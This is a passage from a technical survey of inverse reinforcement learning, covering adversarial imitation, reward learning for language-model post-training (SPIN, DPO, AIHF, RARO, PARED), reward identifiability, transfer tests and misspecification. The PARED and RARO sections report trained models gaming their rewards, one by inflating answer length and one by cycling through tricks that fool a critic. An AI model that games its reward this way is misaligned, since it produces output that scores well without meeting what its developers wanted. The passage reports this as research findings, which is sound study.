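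The pen task also differs in using human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data, and nearly all the scores above rely on artificial demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues also tested PIRO on twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo, labelled with each animal's position and behaviour, which they cut into runs of 30 steps. A meerkat's true reward is unknown, so the researchers compared how often the real and simulated animals visited each part of the enclosure. PIRO had the lowest error, though matching visits is a weaker test than matching a known reward.

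Poker is hard for a different reason, since players cannot see each other's cards and learn the result only at the end of a hand. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) tested AIRL on two-player limit hold'em. Their own method adds behaviour cloning to AIRL's policy update and random noise to the policy's actions. The noise is meant to keep the policy from resembling the expert so quickly that the discriminator no longer provides a useful training signal.

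They trained a new player on each method's learned reward and ran a million tournaments, across 20 seeds, against a player trained on the game's real payoffs. The hybrid's player won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, while AIRL's player lost 693 thousandths. Professionals consider a margin of 50 thousandths meaningful, but the opponent here was a software library's default player and wasn't strong.

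This result is weak evidence about learning from few demonstrations, because the dataset held more than a million state-action pairs. Players who fold never reveal their cards, so Silue and colleagues had to leave out every fold, and the learner saw no examples of when to give up a hand. More data of the same kind would not fix this. The hybrid can also fit its reward directly to true rewards where those are available. Silue and colleagues do not say whether they did this in poker, where it could account for part of the improvement.

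### Borrowing demonstrations from related tasks

In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) study a learner that has a few demonstrations of a target task, many demonstrations of related tasks, and a simulator for the target task only. For example, a robot might have to learn to pick up mugs of any shape from only a few examples, along with recordings of other kitchen work.

The MPG method trains one discriminator for all the tasks. The discriminator takes a whole demonstration and a single state-action pair, and estimates whether the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. Its training uses pairs from the same task as positive examples, and pairs from other tasks or from the learner's own runs as negative ones. The discriminator can thus learn from related tasks what makes an action fit a demonstration, then apply this to a task with only a few demonstrations.

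Because a discriminator gives little guidance far from the expert's route, MPG adds a second function, $p(s)$, which estimates how many steps away the nearest expert state is. Training sets $p$ to zero on expert states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, subject to

$$p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the cost of one step. This limit keeps $p$ from exceeding the length of the shortest known way back. If $\zeta$ is 0.1, a street three moves from the recorded route gets a value of 0.3. The full reward is

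$$d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,[\,p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\,],$$

where $d$ is the discriminator's output and $\lambda$ a weight. Each move back towards the route now earns $0.1\lambda$, even where $d$ is flat. Driving in a circle earns nothing from the second term, because its gains and losses cancel.

MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average across tests with mazes, block stacking and handling objects with a robot arm. Liu and Zhang compared it with the strongest of nine other methods on each task, and MPG's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher on average.

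MPG replaces demonstrations of the target task with demonstrations of other tasks, so it does not reduce the total number someone has to record. It also uses the discriminator a second time, to extend a small set of demonstrations. When the discriminator is confident enough that one of the learner's own states is expert behaviour, MPG treats it as an expert state and trains $p$ towards zero there. If the discriminator is wrong, both parts of the reward then lead the learner to the same mistake.

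## Learning rewards from demonstrations in language models

Developers of language models can collect good answers from experts, but they have no formula for what makes an explanation clear or a poem good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that they therefore have to build neural reward models from human data, which distinguishes training language models from conventional reinforcement learning.

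### Prompts as states, answers as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. It is often simpler to treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action with a single reward $r(x,y)$. A demonstration is then a prompt with an expert's answer, and the model is the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$. Environment interactions are answers the model generates during training.

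Each action adds a token to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them exactly. The $V$ terms in the likelihood therefore cancel even with only a handful of demonstrations. The learner can also start from any point in an expert's answer by taking the text up to that point as its prompt, while a robot would need a special simulator to do this. The difficulty is that there are far too many possible answers to list.

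Most methods replace the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

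where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, this would be the soft-optimal policy from before.

The learned reward now depends on the reference model, because it measures how the expert differs from that model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the expert writes A 80% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the fitted reward gap is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, as in the earlier example. If the reference model writes A 60% of the time, the gap is 0.98, and if it writes A 80% of the time, as the expert does, the gap is zero.

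Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to use demonstrations, is behaviour cloning applied to the expert's answers. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) argues that IRL should generalise better because cloning suffers from compounding error. But it also cites a result that cloning holds up on long tasks if training minimises its loss exactly. Nobody can guarantee that for a neural network, so compounding error may be a problem for SFT, but it is not a decisive argument against it.

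### Training against the model's own answers

The tutorial describes an alternating algorithm that needs only demonstrations:

1. For each prompt $x$ with a demonstration $y$, sample an answer $y'$ from the current model.
2. Train the reward to score the demonstration higher, by maximising the average of $\log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$.
3. Train the model on the new reward, with the KL penalty.
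4. Return to step 1.

The underlying max-min game is linear in the difference between the two scores, so an unbounded reward could grow forever. The log-sigmoid in step 2 prevents this in most cases, but it also changes what the reward measures. In the two-answer example, the best reward gap becomes $\ln 4$ minus the model's log-odds of writing A. This gap is 1.39 when the model writes A half the time and zero when the model matches the expert. The reward is therefore a local correction to the latest model, like GAIL's reward.

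Step 3, however, applies this correction to the original reference model. If the reference model writes A half the time, $\beta = 1$, and both steps run to completion, the first round raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. The next reward gap is zero, so the penalty pulls the model back to 50%, and the cycle repeats forever. A smaller $\beta$ makes the swings larger. One remedy, used by ML-IRL, is to keep the linear objective and take small reward steps. Another is to measure the KL penalty from the latest model, so that step 3 applies each correction to the model it was computed for.

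### SPIN: one network for both

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, takes the second approach and also removes the separate reward network. Let $\pi_t$ be the model from the last round. If the next model $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty measured from $\pi_t$, the formula for $\pi_r$ can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

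The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when step 2 compares them. What remains is an objective for the model alone:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each round raises the probability of the demonstrations relative to the model's previous answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same substitution for pairs of answers that people have ranked.

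This saves memory and avoids a reinforcement-learning stage, but the objective constrains only the answers that appear in the pairs. The tutorial gives an example for DPO with three possible answers. The reference model writes the first two equally often and never writes the third, and the only comparison favours the first over the second. Any model that never writes the second answer minimises DPO's loss, even one that nearly always writes the third. A model trained on an explicit reward with a KL penalty cannot learn to write the third answer, because the reference model gives it a probability of zero.

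Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with the alternating algorithm on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Both methods continued training on the same data. The table gives average scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Alternating algorithm with a separate reward | 6.33 | 6.60 |

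After SPIN's second round, the model scored below the 5.37 it had before training. One possible cause is overshooting. In the two-answer example, if each round maximises SPIN's objective exactly and $\beta$ is below one half, the model overshoots the expert's rate by more each round.

A similar method also deteriorated in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), which ran three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the better one and the model's as the worse one. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to about 32% after the second and third. However, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote its best poems after the third round.

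### Adding human preferences

Developers usually have preference data as well as demonstrations. In the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fine-tune the model on demonstrations. They then fit a reward to pairs of answers that people have ranked, and train the model on that reward, which stays fixed. The demonstrations shape the reference model but not the reward.

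*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits one reward to both demonstrations and human rankings. Its objective adds a weighted log-likelihood of the demonstrations to the log-likelihood of the rankings. Each round of the algorithm, AIHF, improves the model on the current reward and then updates the reward once. The update raises the score of a demonstration relative to the model's own answer, and the score of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The convergence theorem gives the same rates as ML-IRL's.

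Li and colleagues also explain why pooling the data can help. RLHF's final policy is soft-optimal for the sum of two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations and one fitted to the preferences, so a small, noisy dataset can count as much as a large one. Suppose 80 of 100 demonstrations give answer A, but in five comparisons annotators happen to prefer A only once. The demonstrations imply a reward gap of $\ln 4$ and the comparisons a gap of $-\ln 4$, so with $\beta = 1$ the RLHF policy writes A half the time. AIHF in effect pools the counts and writes A in 81 cases out of 105, or 77%.

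A developer using RLHF could also give the five comparisons less weight by strengthening the KL penalty. With $\beta = 2$, the policy would write A 67% of the time. Pooling makes this adjustment automatically, but it assumes that demonstrators and annotators share preferences.

The first experiments used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 10,000 demonstrations from a dataset of helpful and harmless replies. A separate reward model scored the results. AIHF scored higher than RLHF at every model size and stayed closer to the starting model. It also outperformed RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 preference pairs. On simulated robots, AIHF improved on a cloned policy, but RLHF did not. The published version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), reports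 that the advantage is largest when one kind of data is much scarcer than the other.

These comparisons change two things at once, because AIHF trains its reward on more data and also updates it repeatedly. The tutorial includes a partial test of the data alone, in which the AIHF reward was trained on preferences plus demonstrations, with the rejected answers coming from the starting model instead of a model that kept changing. On RewardBench, which checks how often a reward ranks the better answer first, average accuracy rose from 71.2% with preferences alone to 72.6%. The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. At least part of AIHF's benefit therefore comes from the extra data.

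### When a separate reward adds anything to fine-tuning

A basic objection to learning a reward from demonstrations alone is that the reward network and sampling may add computation without improving on SFT. If the reward can be any function, every policy that can produce the same answers as the reference model, with whatever probabilities, is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Requiring the policy to be optimal for a reward then rules out none of these policies, so maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations gives the same result as SFT. Li and colleagues derive this for a finite list of answers, where an unrestricted reward leads to a policy that produces each answer exactly as often as the demonstrations do.

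*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) accepts that sampling from a model creates no new information about what people want, but argues that learning a separate reward helps when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A learner can then find a good reward from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct fine-tuning has to choose among all policies. The paper studies preference data, but the argument also applies to demonstrations. It is consistent with the earlier bounds for learning from correct answers, which depend on the number of candidate rewards.

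In Countdown, for example, checking whether an expression equals 24 takes one line of arithmetic, while finding such an expression can take dozens of attempts. A reward that captured this check would apply to every new puzzle, including those whose solutions look nothing like the demonstrations. This argument is weaker for a large reward network, which can memorise the demonstrations just as a policy can.

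### Learning reasoning that the demonstrations leave out

Cai and colleagues give a second reason for using a reward. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but most demonstrations contain only the answer. To compute how likely the model is to give that answer, the learner would have to add up the answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, which is impractical. With a reward, the learner can instead sample some reasoning and an answer, score only the answer, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to high scores.

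Their method, RARO, trains a critic to compare an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question and either identify the expert's or declare a tie. On mathematics problems, the critic earns a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

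The tie addresses a weakness of the tutorial's algorithm, which always labels the model's answer as worse than the expert's. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable when the expert data are high quality. The labels cancel out if the model writes exactly like the expert and the reward cannot memorise individual answers. But a large reward network with one demonstration per prompt can keep distinguishing the model's answers from the expert's by their wording, and it then penalises a correct answer because the expert phrased it differently. If the model finds a better answer than the expert's, the label is wrong. Ties solve only part of this, since the critic is still rewarded for recognising the expert's answer rather than for judging quality.

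The critic and the policy are the same language model with different instructions, and each gradient step trains both roles on a mixed batch. The updates are therefore simultaneous, which was riskier than alternating in the earlier calculations, although the order hardly mattered when steps were small. RARO trained steadily on Countdown and mathematics. On poetry, both roles' rewards and the validation score oscillated, though the validation score trended upward. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity, because many styles of poem can be equally good.

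In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing parts of the method shows which ones keep it stable. The metric is accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% | Not described |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Not described |
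| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward became much noisier |
| Critic answers without reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% | Severe oscillation after about 300 steps, then constant ties |

The last row shows a cycle like those in the two-action example. Without old answers to train on, the critic stopped detecting earlier tricks, and the policy rotated through them. In the full method, half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of all past answers.

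The next table compares RARO with SFT and with reinforcement learning that uses a program to check answers. Poetry has no such program, so its score is how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

| Task | SFT | RARO | With an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

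Much of the gain over SFT seems to come from the extra reasoning. SFT's accuracy on Countdown stayed at 40.7% however many tokens the model could use, while RARO's rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 40.9% with 512 and 61.3% with 4,096. The mathematics result also suggests that easy checking doesn't fully explain the gain, since Cai and colleagues point out that verifying a mathematics answer often means solving the problem from scratch.

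None of this shows that RARO can learn from a few examples. The three datasets contained between 40,000 and 131,000 demonstrations.

### When the model outgrows its reward

A model can also exploit a reward that no longer fits it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) observed this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, using a reward simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of several topics, and the length. A small classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the log of the probability that the answer is a demonstration.

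The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The researchers first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, then trained the classifier and froze it while the model learned from its reward. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated the demonstration as more typical of the expert than the model's answer in fewer than 8% of held-out comparisons.

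This happened because the classifier had learned to score longer answers as more like demonstrations, even past the expert's length. For an answer to an adult, its coefficients imply that going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplied the odds of being classed as expert by about ten, ignoring interactions with other features.

When the researchers refitted the classifier during training, using both its initial data and recent answers, answer length stayed near 648 tokens. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model to the original, excluding ties. With SFT alone, the rate was 79.0%.

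| Starting point and features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After SFT, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a large difference only when the reward contained a feature that the model could exploit. Leaving out length worked almost as well, but that requires knowing in advance which feature the model will exploit. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from alternating between classifier and model updates. Their classifier has only eight features, so it is far less able to overfit than a neural discriminator.

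The frozen reward failed partly because a classifier's reward, like GAIL's, only corrects the model whose answers the classifier was trained on. Favoring longer answers may have been right at first, but the fixed reward kept favoring them after the model's answers were long enough. A converged maximum-likelihood reward is safer to freeze, though it can still be wrong for answers unlike any encountered in training.

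PARED also worked with 500 demonstrations, where it reached 65.5% after SFT, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone. Such a small reward function can be learned from little data, and the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness already reflects much human judgement. With 4,000 demonstrations, the gain over simpler methods was less consistent. DPO after SFT reached 82.0%, not far below PARED's 85.8%. On a Gemma model, PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, while maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. A single model judged all these comparisons, so some of the differences may reflect its stylistic biases.

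### Joint updates that stop only when the reward is flat

Even with refitting, the loop may not end with a useful reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies rewards fitted to rankings by many annotators. Such a reward converts an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and computes a score from the embedding. A richer embedding captures more of the annotators' distinctions but also exposes more contradictions between them. If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

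Joint training does not necessarily find the right balance. In each round of the loop that Dong and colleagues analyse, the learner fits the embedding and reward to the current answers, then reweights each answer in proportion to the exponential of its reward. They prove that neither source of error is sure to shrink from one round to the next. They also prove that the loop can stop only where the reward is constant over all the answers that still occur, and so no longer ranks them, because any difference in reward would change the mixture of answers again.

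Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and annotators prefer A two thirds of the time. The fitted reward gap is $\ln 2$ in every round, so each round can double the odds of A. Starting from even odds, ten doublings make A 1,024 times as common as B. The loop stops changing the policy only when B has disappeared, which leaves no pairs of different answers to compare.

This depends on reweighting the latest mixture of answers in every round. With a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference model, as in RLHF and AIHF, the same reward gap of $\ln 2$ would keep the odds at two to one, and the reward would still rank A above B. SPIN measures the penalty from its latest model, but the demonstrations keep the odds from growing without limit. It can stop changing when it matches the expert's frequencies, where the reward implied by its last update is also flat.

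## Whether a stable result is the right reward

Three claims about a finished training run are easy to confuse: that the updates converged, that the policy imitates the expert, and that the learned reward is what the expert cares about. Update schedules and trust regions mainly help with convergence. A policy can imitate well without convergence, as in the five-round cycle, where the average policy matched the expert while the reward kept changing. Updates can also converge when the policy imitates poorly, for example at a poor local optimum of a neural-network reward.

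Even if the updates converge and the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the reward can be wrong. If the reward has a weight for tolls but none for tunnels, the learner will attribute the river-road driver's dislike of tunnels to the toll. Its policy will match the driver's choices exactly until the city abolishes the toll, when the policy will switch to the tunnel and the driver will still avoid it.

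### Three rewards for one taxi driver

Adding the missing feature would not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a taxi driver spends each hour at one of two ranks, the airport or the station. At the end of the hour, a left turn brings the taxi back to the same rank and a right turn takes it to the other. The driver's true reward is 1 for each hour at the station and 0 at the airport, and the discount factor is 0.9. From either rank, the soft-optimal policy chooses the turn that leads to the station 71% of the time.

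Potential-based shaping changes a reward without changing the policy. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run, the potential added on reaching each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the station has a potential of 10 and the airport 0, the new reward is 9 for driving to the station, −9 for leaving it, and 0 for staying at either rank.

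Entropy does not remove this freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that with an entropy weight of 1, a policy $\pi$ is soft-optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, which leaves one free number per state. Setting $v$ to zero gives a reward that is just the log of the driver's own action probabilities.

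The table compares this reward with the true one and the shaped one. All three explain the driver's behaviour perfectly, so a learner could converge to any of them. The last three rows show how often a soft-optimal policy takes the turn to the station.

| | True reward | Shaped reward | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, left | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Airport, right | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| Station, left | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
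| Station, right | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |
| Original conditions | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 62% | 99% | 71% |
| Roadworks swap left and right | 71% | 0% | 29% |

After the roadworks, the shaped reward still gives 9 for turning right at the airport, although that turn now brings the taxi straight back to the airport. The policy therefore keeps the taxi circling there.

### Evidence that separates the rewards

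The row for a discount factor of 0.5 suggests that we could find the true reward by observing a second driver who has the same preferences but cares less about the future. If that driver takes the turn to the station 62% of the time, we can rule out both wrong rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided these differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same setting.

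Small differences between the experts help little in practice. In the taxi example, the value of an hour at the station equals the difference between the two drivers' log-odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. If both log-odds are off by 0.1, the estimate can be off by 0.5 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and by 20 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues also warn that a well-conditioned pair of problems is important in practice because of estimation errors.

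A deadline can also identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this in deterministic environments, and algorithms that test whether an environment meets them. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions, for a reward that stays the same over time. Suppose the taxi driver's shift ends after two turns and nothing afterwards matters. With the true reward, the driver makes the last turn at random, because no hour remains to spend at either rank, but the driver would still turn to the station 71% of the time if the log-probabilities were the reward. A learner needs many complete shifts to see this difference, because each shift has only one last turn.

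Another solution is to restrict the reward to states. If the taxi driver's reward depends only on the rank, the observed 71% implies that an hour at the station is worth exactly 1 more than an hour at the airport. This reward still applies after the roadworks because it does not depend on turns. Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that, for robots, preferences over states are less tied to the dynamics in which the expert acted.

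But state-only rewards cannot represent an expert who cares about something in the action itself, such as how much fuel a manoeuvre uses. They can also remain ambiguous. If the taxi had to change ranks every hour, adding 9 to the airport's reward and subtracting 10 from the station's would never affect the driver's choices.

### Estimating every reward that fits

A learner can estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, as AceIRL does, instead of selecting one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines this feasible reward set as all rewards between −1 and 1 under which the expert's policy is optimal without an entropy term. An estimated set is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, action and step.

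With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and a failure probability of $\delta$, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

samples in the worst case when transition probabilities can change from step to step. Each sample is one trial of an action in a state the learner chooses. The bound assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it counts interactions with a simulator and says nothing about the number of demonstrations.

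For 100 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/32, the lower bound, including its constants, is about 1.5 million samples. Sampling every state and action equally often matches this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, but those factors are so large that the algorithm's guaranteed upper bound for the same problem is about 620 billion samples.

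Even if the learner knows exactly which rewards fit the demonstrations, it must still decide how to act in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to do this. The learner can pick any reward that fits, though it may not be the right one. It can minimise its loss under the worst reward in the set, which may make it too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Or it can minimise its average loss over the set, which they favour.

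Because expected return is linear in the reward, minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid. The set of feasible rewards is unbounded unless the learner limits it, so the average depends on the limits it chooses. Lazzati and Metelli show that the common choice, weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They choose limits that remove this bias, derive a formula for the centroid, and estimate it from recordings alone.

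Suppose the learner gives equal weight to travel time, tolls and a dislike of tunnels as explanations for the driver's preference of 0.69 for the river road. If the city abolishes the toll, the average preference falls to 0.46. This is a reasonable compromise, but it matches none of the three possible drivers. The centroid limits the error from a wrong guess without adding evidence about the driver.

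### Transfer tests

Researchers can test a learned reward more directly by freezing it, changing the environment, and training a new policy on it. Zeng and colleagues did this with the disabled Ant that Fu and colleagues used to test AIRL. They gave each method one expert trajectory from the intact robot. They also tried transferring the demonstrations instead of the reward, so that the learner inferred a reward in the disabled body from demonstrations by the intact one.

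| Method | Reward carried over | Demonstrations carried over |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |

ML-IRL's reward is the best of the learned ones, but it yields only 59% of the score that the true reward does. IQ-Learn's reward is useless here, as expected, because it depends on the old body's dynamics. AIRL's score matches the one Fu and colleagues reported, and Zeng and colleagues could not get AIRL to work well on the standard robots, so they may have taken the score from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the test.

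In 2026, Diwan and colleagues tested transfer with 30 demonstrations per robot, using a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features. They compared it with AIRL and with NEAR, which derives a reward from a generative model of the expert's data. They normalised scores so that expert performance is about 1.

| Change of environment | TRIRL | AIRL | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze, maze flipped | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
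| Ant, front legs disabled | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Half-Cheetah, headwind | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah, Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

TRIRL is well ahead in every test, but its advantage over ML-IRL is unknown because the two papers used different amounts of data and different scales. Diwan and colleagues also retrained policies from scratch on the frozen rewards without changing the environment. Even TRIRL's reward did not fully reproduce the behaviour it was learned with. Its score on the Ant fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while AIRL's fell from 0.59 to 0.10.

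A high transfer score is limited evidence that a reward is right, because it shows only that the reward ranks behaviour well enough in one altered environment. Many different rewards for moving forward would pass the Ant test. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the search for a new policy may have failed even though the reward was good. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy in one environment but different policies in another.

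### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

A reward can also fail to transfer when the dynamics stay the same and only the starting point or goal changes. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained several methods on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square from different directions. The maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four recorded paths and low everywhere else. From new starting points, this reward gave a new policy almost no indication of which way to go.

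Their own method, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. In each round, the policy takes one gradient step on the current reward. The learner then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, and works backwards through the policy step to find what change in the reward would have reduced that difference. The reward therefore has to guide the policy wherever it goes during training, including places the expert never visited. On the point task, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that rises towards the centre from every direction.

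Szot and colleagues then used 100 demonstrations to teach a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. With the original range of targets, the policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded in 100% of attempts and those trained on AIRL's in 96%. With the widest range of new targets, the rates were 76% and 34%. AIRL's old policy succeeded in 38% of attempts on these new targets without retraining, so training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked no better than reusing the old one.

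These results partly measure how easy a reward is to learn from, which is separate from whether it is right. On the point task, a policy trained on AIRL's reward reached the goal after three times as much training, because the arms of the X meet there. Shaping can widen a narrow peak in the reward without changing the optimal policy. An optimiser with enough training could therefore find that policy with either reward, but one with limited training succeeds only with the wider peak. The overfitting also probably depends on using a flexible neural network, since a maximum-entropy reward with distance to the goal as its only feature could not have formed an X.

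### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these methods assume a particular link between the expert's goals and the expert's behaviour. One way this can fail is that the learner cannot reproduce what the expert does. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues separate the resulting misspecification error from the errors due to imperfect optimisation and too few demonstrations, and point out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it. For their method that needs only a moderate number of demonstrations, the bound on the imitation gap includes

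$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\,\lVert d^{\pi} - d^{E} \rVert_1,$$

where $d^\pi$ and $d^E$ are the normalised occupancy measures of policy $\pi$ and the expert, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can execute. If the closest policy differs from the expert by 0.02 in total and the discount factor is 0.99, this term is 6 points out of a possible 100, however many demonstrations the learner has.

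The inferred reward can be much less accurate than the learned behaviour. If two junctions look identical to the learner's camera, and the expert always turns left at one and right at the other, then in the learner's data the expert turns left half the time. Maximum-entropy IRL then converges to a reward gap of zero between the two turns, as if the expert had no preference, although the expert has a strong preference at each junction.

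The expert may also not be soft-optimal, because people make systematic mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. To work out how much this matters, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite.

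Their results for the soft-optimal model depend on what the learner gets wrong:

- If the observed policy differs even slightly from the soft-optimal one, no distance below 1 can be guaranteed.
- If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed.
- An error in the weight on entropy does no harm, because it only rescales the reward.

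When an expert is nearly indifferent, a small error in the policy can reverse the inferred preference. A reward gap of 0.02 makes the expert pick A 50.5% of the time, and a gap of −0.02 makes it 49.5%, a difference of only one percentage point. The same error matters much less when the expert has a strong preference. If the observed rate is 79% instead of 80%, the inferred gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.32.

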